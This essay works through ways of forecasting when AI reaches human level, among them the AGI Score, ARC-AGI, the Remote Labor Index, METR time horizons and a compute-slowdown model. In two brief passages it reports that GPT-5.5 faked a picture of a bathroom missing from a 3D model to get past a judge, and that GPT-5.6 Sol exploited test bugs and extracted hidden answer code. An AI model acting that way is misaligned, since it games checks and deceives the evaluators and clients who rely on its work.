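The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are organised. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many kinds of test and finding which results tend to go together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it, made each worth 10% of the total score, and divided each into narrower skills.

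On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten points: four for finding the rule behind a pattern, two for deduction, two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation. The adaptation part includes a card-sorting test designed for people, in which the only clue to the sorting rule is whether each choice was right. GPT-5 lost the adaptation point and two of the four points for finding rules, so it scored seven.

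The table shows all ten scores. The dates in the last column extend each ability's progress in a straight line from its two scores. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give these dates.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2026 |
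| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | No date |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | No date |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 2029 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | No date |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Long-term memory storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as the ending of a story the user shared the day before. Both models scored zero on this. Retrieval covers how easily a model recalls what it learned in training and how well it avoids making things up. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding fabrication.

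Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than fixing a set of questions, and they let anyone do the grading, so they expect different graders to reach different totals. GPT-5 scored 58% in the first version of their paper.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to have graded any models newer than GPT-5. Their project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 scores. Any extrapolation therefore starts from a model that is more than a year old.

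### Dates from two scores

If GPT-4 is the starting point, 73 points remained in March 2023. GPT-5 covered 30 of them in 2.4 years, so f is 41%:

2.4 × (1 − 0.41)/0.41 ≈ 3.4 years

Counting from August 2025, that gives the start of 2029, at a speed of about 12.5 points a year. Because f is large, an error of one percentage point in f changes the result by less than two months, far less than in Hanson's survey. If graders had given GPT-5 five points more or less, the date would move by about a year.

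Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, because the last few points are harder to get. The usual choice is a logistic curve, in which the ratio of points won to points missing grows by a constant percentage each year. That ratio was 27 to 73 for GPT-4 and 57 to 43 for GPT-5, a 3.6-fold increase. At that pace, reaching a score of 95%, or a ratio of 19 to 1, would take another five years.

| Method | 95% | 99% | 100% |
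|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the totals | 2028 | End of 2028 | Start of 2029 |
| Logistic curve through the totals | 2030 | 2033 | Never |
| Straight line for each ability | No date | No date | No date |

A line and a curve of this kind can each be fitted to two points, so we can't use the scores to judge which of the first two methods is better.

The third method gives no date because three abilities, memory storage, retrieval and speed, didn't improve between the two models. For memory storage f is zero, and the formula divides by f. If the other seven abilities kept improving at their own rates until they reached full marks, the total would stop at 77% in 2032. The 2029 date therefore depends on progress in the three that didn't improve, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points.

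However, a lack of progress between two models is weak evidence about the next one. GPT-4 also scored zero for reasoning, vision and hearing, but GPT-5 scored seven, four and six points for them. If models before GPT-4 scored zero too, the same method applied in 2023 would have given no date for those abilities.

The total could also grow more slowly. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, which the original GPT-4 lacked. A company can add images and sound to a text model only once, so the next ten points may be harder to gain.

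### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Adding up ten scores lets excellent mathematics compensate for a missing memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this exaggerates how close AI is to human level. He uses a family of averages:

average = (mean of s^p)^(1/p)

Here s is the score for each ability. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more, and at very low values only the weakest one matters. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. In the version of the scores where GPT-5's ordinary average is 58%, it gets 16% when p is 0 and practically nothing when p is −1. Its overall result is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. A straight line through those two results reaches 100% in about 2036.

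One argument for the stricter measure is that abilities depend on each other. Someone who can't hold a problem in mind will struggle to reason about it, however much they know. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition already rules out offsetting weak abilities with strong ones, since it requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities. On that reading, GPT-5 does not meet the definition, whatever its total score.

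Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, shows how much one missing ability can matter. He still scored above average on IQ tests, but he couldn't live independently.

The argument for allowing some offsetting is that a model can work around its weaknesses. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. People do similar things when they take notes or use search engines. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Whether they are right probably depends on the job. A system could do well on a two-day project that comes with all the necessary files, but do badly as an employee who has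 to learn how a company works.

A more practical problem with Fourati's measure is that tiny changes in the weakest score have large effects on the result. A true zero would make most of his averages zero, so he replaces it with a very small positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of zero, its overall result would be about 36% rather than 24%. Fourati tries raising the storage score to 30% and finds a large improvement. The same calculation then gives an overall result of about 55%.

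The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes a list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, that treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If we average GPT-5's scores for storage and retrieval, no ability has a score of zero, and its result on Fourati's measure again rises to about 55%. The ordinary average rises only from 58% to 62%. Fourati is right that the total hides a serious weakness, but his measure is a poor basis for extrapolation.

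The ten abilities may not suit AI. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether applying the theory behind them to language models is a category error. Researchers derived the theory from patterns in people's test results, and a language model's strengths may divide up quite differently.

### The remaining obstacles

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, another co-author of the definition, and the writer Laura Hiscott go through the missing points. They sort the advances that might be needed into three sizes: ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, and a change as fundamental as the transformer. They expect ordinary work to be enough for everything except memory storage.

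The evidence is strongest for spatial reasoning. On part of the SPACE test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. At that rate, models would have matched people by about mid-2026. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of a layout, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%.

Khoja and Hiscott also argue that several weaknesses may share one cause. Models did worse than most people on visual pattern puzzles, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same puzzles as text. That suggests they had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them, so better vision would also raise the reasoning score.

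Khoja and Hiscott's case is weaker for intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to help, but they had no trend to cite.

Memory storage is the most uncertain obstacle, because a model's internal settings stay frozen after training. They think one medium-sized breakthrough could solve it, perhaps a method that keeps adjusting those settings as the model works. Their main evidence is that the heads of the leading companies say they are working on the problem. That makes a solution more likely, but it is weak evidence of when one will arrive.

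Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage even if it got full marks for everything else, so his forecast requires progress there. His dates are close to those from the straight line and the logistic curve, which reach 95% in 2028 and 2030. But he knew both scores when he made the forecast, so the agreement isn't independent support. Khoja and his coauthors together said only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

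### When a test runs out of room

Scores on a single test can rise much faster than the AGI Score did. In ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and according to Fourati one version of GPT-5 reached about 10%. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in April 2026. In September OpenAI (2026) reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

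We can check how well someone could have predicted this from the first two scores, dating the second to GPT-5's release in August 2025:

| Score | Straight-line forecast | Logistic forecast | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | April 2028 | May 2026 | April 2026 |
| 95% | August 2028 | August 2026 | September 2026 |

The straight line was wrong by about two years, while the logistic curve was right to within about a month. Some of that accuracy is luck, because a first score of 4% instead of 3% would have moved the curve's predicted dates by several months. The result is still a reason to prefer the curve for a single test that starts near zero.

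But forecasting the score correctly isn't the same as forecasting human-level reasoning. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and requires solvers to work out unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that every leading model scored below 1%, while people solved all the environments. That spring, AI therefore seemed to be either 85% or less than 1% of the way to human level at abstract puzzles, depending on the version of the test.

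The scoring exaggerates the difference. The test squares the ratio of a person's steps to the system's, so a system that takes ten times as many steps as a person gets 1% rather than 10%. The score also depends on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view.

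Mathematics scores jumped similarly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and 14 months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. These changes can explain only a little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole tier would be only about 9% on the remaining problems.

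Faulty questions are common in other tests too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, at rates from 2% to 42%. A perfect system may never reach 100% on such a test, so the last few points can be meaningless.

Scores jump like this partly because of how people design tests. Test makers usually want questions that current models get wrong, so the first scores are near zero however far AI has already come. If the questions are similar in difficulty, then once models can answer one, they can soon answer most of them. A rise from 3% to 95% may then represent a small part of the distance to human level. Judging a chess program by its results instead of on a logarithmic scale has the same problem.

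The AGI Score avoids some of this because its tasks come from tests of people and graders can replace examples that models have seen in training. But it also stops measuring progress in an area once a model reaches the maximum score there. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so progress on FrontierMath since then adds nothing to the total.

Fourati used ARC-AGI-2 to support his measure, because his 24% for GPT-5 was close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on the puzzles. The rise in puzzle scores to 95% makes that match look like a coincidence, since it would be surprising if a model's weakest abilities had all improved as quickly as its scores on one kind of puzzle.

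### The share of paid work

Another way to measure the distance is to count how many real jobs AI can do. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average of 28.9 hours of human work per project and a median price of $200. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if at least two think a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good.

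The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news article. The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

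Extrapolating from the first two results at a constant rate would have put a score of 100% in early 2031. Extrapolating from the first and latest results puts it in the middle of 2028, so four months of new results brought the date forward by more than two years. A logistic curve through the same two results reaches 95% in late 2027. Welingelichte Kringen also reports the Center for AI Safety's claim that the score doubles every three months. At that rate, the score would pass 100% by spring 2027, which is impossible, so the doubling has to end before then.

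Some of the increase came from changes to the test setup. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI criticised each draft before the model submitted it. The newer setup is better for measuring what AI can do today, but the change makes the models seem to have improved faster than they did.

Human level on this test is probably below 100%, because reviewers wouldn't always think a second freelancer's work on the same job was as good as the first one's. If freelancers passed 70% of the time, AI at 41.3% would have covered 59% of the distance, and extending the trend in a straight line would put human level in the summer of 2027.

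People still have to judge the projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with people about earlier models, but the AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that wasn't in its 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

The index has a clearer meaning than an average of abilities, since 41% is a share of actual paid projects. But it isn't a share of all remote work, because the index leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients or take a long time to evaluate. A lack of lasting memory would probably matter most in those jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in this and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, and conclude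 that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

Results from an actual workplace support them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, is more impressed by Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He still finds that it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

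## Task length, and the effect of slower growth in computing power

Another way to measure progress is by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Forecasts based on METR's results depend heavily on whether we count progress in minutes or in doublings. As of February 2026, AI would need about 38 years to reach tasks that take a person a working month if it gained the same number of minutes every year, but only about 1.4 years if it gained the same number of doublings every year.

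### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times or, where METR has no reliable times, an estimate.
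2. An AI system attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

The curve has this form:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time at tasks a quarter as long as h. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits that pattern, with horizons of about 4 hours at 80% and at least 16 hours at 50%.

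A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI is usually several times faster at the tasks it completes. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

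### Minutes or doublings

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This section uses one working month, or 167 hours, as an illustrative end point. The rest is arithmetic based on these figures, not a forecast by METR.

- In minutes, AI went from 3.5 to 720 on the way to 10,020, so f is 7.15%. The time remaining is 2.9 × (1 − 0.0715)/0.0715, or about 38 years.
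- In doublings, AI covered log₂(720/3.5) = 7.7 of the log₂(10,020/3.5) = 11.5 it needs, so f is 67%. The time remaining is 2.9 × (1 − 0.669)/0.669, or about 1.4 years.

A working month is an arbitrary end point. The choice matters enormously if we count minutes, but much less if we count doublings:

| End point | Covered, in minutes | Years remaining | Covered, in doublings | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
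| One month (167 hours) | 7% | 38 | 67% | 1.4 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 0.6% | 480 | 51% | 2.8 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 0.015% | 19,000 | 38% | 4.8 |

METR pointed out in its original paper that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because it could do tasks of any length that people can. If the end point is infinite, f is zero on both scales, and steady doubling never reaches it. Estimating a date for AGI therefore requires either choosing a finite task length that is long enough to count as AGI or assuming that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

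Doublings are clearly the better scale for the period measured so far. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line. Results from later in 2026 also support this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a work week.

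If we count that as 40 hours and date it to the model's release in September 2026, the minutes forecast for month-long tasks moves from 2063 to 2037. The doublings forecast moves only from July to June 2027. The 40-hour figure is rough, second-hand and from a newer set of tasks, but even 20 hours would have brought the minutes forecast forward by more than a decade.

### How firm the measurements are

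In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered the task-length estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. With the old figure, month-long tasks would have been 31 years away instead of 38 if the distance is measured in minutes, and 1.3 years away instead of 1.4 if it is measured in doublings.

The statistical uncertainty is far larger. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which gives 4 to 95 years if progress is measured in minutes and five months to 2.3 years if it is measured in doublings. Lee explains that the upper limit of the model's ability was hard to estimate because it solved some of METR's hardest tasks. He also quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

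METR warns that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until autumn 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Cheating can affect the estimate even more than the shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test setup more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR didn't consider either figure reliable. If the end point is a one-month horizon, AI is either 66% of the way there or well past it by these figures.

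The doubling time is also uncertain and depends on which models METR includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The March correction lowered the horizons of recent models, so the two shorter times were probably a little too short. Metavert gives tenfold growth a year since 2024, or a doubling every 110 days (3.6 months). Faisal reports the same doubling time from METR's November update.

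The table shows when month-long tasks would arrive if we start from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% |
|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | Early 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | Mid-2027 |
| 110 days (November update) | Spring 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | January 2027 |

METR's 2025 paper extrapolated from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 at a doubling time of 218 days, which put month-long tasks in late 2029. The newer dates are about two years earlier, mainly because horizons have since grown faster.

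### Software tests and real work

An AI system that succeeds at month-long software tasks half the time may still be far from human level, for several reasons that METR itself gives. METR compares the AI with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, but most professionals know their project's history. Like the projects in the Remote Labor Index, METR's tasks are better defined than most work, and they cover only software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

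METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at time horizons for other kinds of task, including driving and using a computer's ordinary menus and windows. These horizons also grew exponentially, but from different levels, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. If the horizon for one kind of work is a hundredth of that for software and grows equally fast, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a delay of two and a half years if horizons double every four and a half months.

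Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measurements are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. He quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, the AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with others, and a mistake has severe consequences in only a few tasks. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

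Some of these problems would shift the dates without changing the trend. If every METR task takes a skilled person a tenth of the recorded time, the measured horizons are ten times too long, and AI will reach month-long tasks 3.3 doublings, or about 15 months, later. Witkin's objection is much more serious if AI also improves more slowly at messy work than at tidy tests.

Recent evidence is mixed. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer tasks and some that require judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer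 models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures for real work at the company. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of its AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's kind of curve to each month's pair of figures, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the horizons are:

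| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

These estimates are rough because two points determine each curve and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. Still, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also gives 16 minutes at 80%, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. It gives nine minutes for similar work at Google. Naam calculates that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure.

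Part of that gap comes from how people measure length. OpenAI's researchers know their projects, so they would finish many of METR's tasks much faster than the people METR timed. Naam cites an estimate that this difference could be up to tenfold, which leaves at least a threefold gap to explain.

Naam also argues that reliable performance at OpenAI improved much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. The 80% row supports this, but the 50% row shows almost the same speed as METR's tests. The agents seem to have become much better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. A 50% horizon may be enough for a company that checks every result, but unsupervised work needs a horizon closer to 99%, which METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure.

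### If computing power grows more slowly

All of these dates assume that horizons keep growing at their past rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from November 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker asked what would happen if computing power didn't. Their model has four steps:

1. A system's horizon, Y, depends on its training computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. They write this as Y = F(A·C). If A doubles, half as much computing power produces an equally good system.
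2. Algorithms improve as in Davidson's model of research, but with experiments, which use computing power E, in place of researchers. The rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β)·E^λ. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.
3. A can grow by a steady percentage only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
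4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total computing power, the growth rate of Y is γ(1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of the total. Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when A·C grows by 1%.

Since horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant in those years. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of horizons.

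Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, using ten times as much computing power for training, with no new algorithms, would make the horizon 2.8 times as long. If experiments also got ten times as much computing power, and algorithms improved accordingly, the horizon would be 7.7 times as long.

They used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Each family contains models of several sizes with almost the same algorithms, so differences in horizon within a family should come from computing power. For Qwen they estimated horizons from scores on other tests. For Llama they used METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

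On logarithmic scales, the 30 data points lay close to parallel straight lines. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after adjusting for the Llama models all having trained on the same amount of text. The lines spanned about a 10,000-fold increase in computing power. They leveled off slightly at the top, so the check supports a constant γ but doesn't prove it.

For the forecast, they reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research computing from tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years up to 2030, they used OpenAI's own projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, computing power grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

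Because of this slowdown, month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive four years late, in 2033. At 80% reliability they arrive seven years late, while week-long tasks at 50% arrive only two years late. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that the old trend puts in 2029 comes one year late, and one that it puts in 2035 comes seven years late.

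The delays would be longer if the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows γ to fall as computing power grows, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

Horizons have grown faster than in either version. If GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 had kept doubling every seven months, as in the old trend, it would have reached 40 hours by about January 2028, even without a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached 40 hours more than a year sooner. Horizons have grown about twice as fast as the old trend, and in this model computing power would also have had to grow twice as fast, about elevenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

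It probably didn't grow that fast everywhere. METR examined internal data at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and it attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. However, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

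Companies have also changed how they use computing power. Systems since o1 use much more of it while working on a problem, a change the model leaves out. They also learn more from practice on tasks that software can score, such as METR's. Moving computing power between uses could raise horizons for a few years without any change in the total, but a company can't do that indefinitely.

### Whether researchers are the bottleneck

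The model assumes that algorithms improve only through experiments, so neither more researchers nor better ones would speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it is simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out AI accelerating its own development through software alone.

In an appendix, they add researchers' labour, L, by replacing E with E^(1−α)·L^α, so a higher α gives labour more weight. They take α to be about 0.67 at OpenAI, which would make labour twice as important as experiments. This is far above the value of zero in their main model.

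Including labour hardly changes the result. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its computing power, so labour accounts for only a small part of past growth even if α is large. Computing power also matters for training, regardless of what produces the algorithms.

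OpenAI's November report offers another way to estimate α. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. If those losses would do equal harm, then 0.7^(1−α) = 0.6^α, and α is about 0.41. This is only a survey about a short period, but it suggests that computing power limits progress more than labour does, though labour also matters.

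The result could change much more if AI does the research labour. Suppose computing power had been growing 3.3-fold a year and its growth rate halved. With Whitfill and colleagues' values, research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep horizons growing at the old rate. No company can hire that fast, but AI's useful work could grow that fast for a while.

But AI researchers run on the same chips as experiments, so slower growth in computing power would slow them too. The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for fewer experiments. If researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, a million AI researchers would mostly add more untested ideas.

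### Spending, chips and power

OpenAI's projections from September 2025 are the least certain part of the forecast, because companies often revise such plans. If OpenAI built up gradually to twice the computing power it projected for 2030, the horizon under the model would be about 1.85 times as long. That would bring the dates forward by about six months if horizons double every seven months, and by about a year if they double every fourteen. A lasting change in the growth rate would move the dates more than a single doubling of the budget.

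OpenAI also rents much of its computing power from other companies, so their capital spending limits how much it can use. More building by those companies moves the estimated date earlier, but with a lag, because a large data centre takes a year or more to finish. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI that these lead times are getting longer and will slow the growth of computing power.

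Limits on chips would move the dates later. The forecast assumes that the computing power each dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. Suppose that rate is about 35% a year, roughly what Xu and Shulman used. If shortages or technical limits stopped this growth while spending kept growing as before, computing power would grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Horizons that doubled every seven months would then take more than nine months to double.

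Electricity would limit the growth of computing power even if money didn't. A company whose computers draw 2 gigawatts today would need about 170 gigawatts in five years if its computing power grew 3.3-fold a year and its chips became 35% more efficient each year. That is over a third of the average electricity use of the United States, so growth at the old rate has to slow within a few years.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also predicts that limits on computing power will somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, with extra work on algorithms making up part of the loss. After its review of Anthropic, however, METR had seen no evidence of a major obstacle in computing power, algorithms or data over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion.

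The effect of a slowdown depends on how far AI has come when the slowdown begins. The table assumes that the growth rates of computing power and horizons both halve at the start of 2028. Horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, starting from either the reported 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 or the estimated 2.2 hours for OpenAI's own research tasks in October.

| Tasks and doubling time | Month-long, no slowdown | Month-long, slowdown | Year-long, no slowdown | Year-long, slowdown |
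|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 110 days | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 196 days | 2027 | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 5 months | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 | 2033 |

If growth in computing power slows in 2028, the slowdown comes too late to delay month-long work on METR's tasks, even at the slower doubling time. On OpenAI's own research tasks, it delays month-long work by more than a year and year-long work by about three years.

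## Larger economies and more researchers

Inputs to AI research other than computing power could also grow faster or slower. Hanson prefers to start from the economy as a whole. In a post defending *The Age of Em*, he argued that economies now grow mainly through innovation, so the world economy doubles only when people have, on average, doubled their abilities in every sector. If AI advances in step with the other sectors, faster economic growth speeds up AI progress by the same proportion. We can then measure the distance to human level in economic doublings, and the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

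### Counting in doublings of the economy

Hanson starts with three centuries, the middle of the range he drew from his survey, and a world economy that doubles about every fifteen years:

1. Three centuries contain 300/15 = 20 doublings.
2. If ems arrive halfway, ten doublings remain. At the old pace they would take 150 years.
3. Firms could copy ems as easily as software, so he expects an em economy to double every month or faster. The last ten doublings would then take ten months.

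Slower growth has the opposite effect. If the economy doubles every 25 years, twenty doublings take 500 years. If it stops growing, AI never reaches human level. An extrapolation in calendar years would give 300 years in all of these cases.

But Hanson's doubling time of 15 years looks too short. He later wrote on Overcoming Bias that the economy had doubled every 24 years on average since 1980, or every 20 years since 1961. Most of the people in his survey were describing roughly the 1990s and 2000s. If the economy was doubling every 24 years while their fields covered 5 or 10% of the distance, three centuries of progress at that pace amount to 12.5 doublings rather than 20. The forecast is still 300 years if growth continues as before. It would be 500 years only if growth slowed from one doubling every 15 years to one every 25. If ems arrived halfway, about six doublings would remain instead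 of ten.

Hanson then considers several adjustments to the ten doublings after ems arrive:

- An em economy can grow by making more ems, without inventing anything. If half its growth comes from copying workers, each step of innovation takes two economic doublings, and ten steps take twenty months.
- AI has depended partly on faster computers, and he expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades, relative to other technologies. That also means more economic doublings for the same progress in AI.
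- Researchers could inspect a working em and experiment with its circuits, which might speed up AI in particular. He compares this to reading another programmer's tangled code and doubts it would even double the relative speed. If it did, five doublings would remain.

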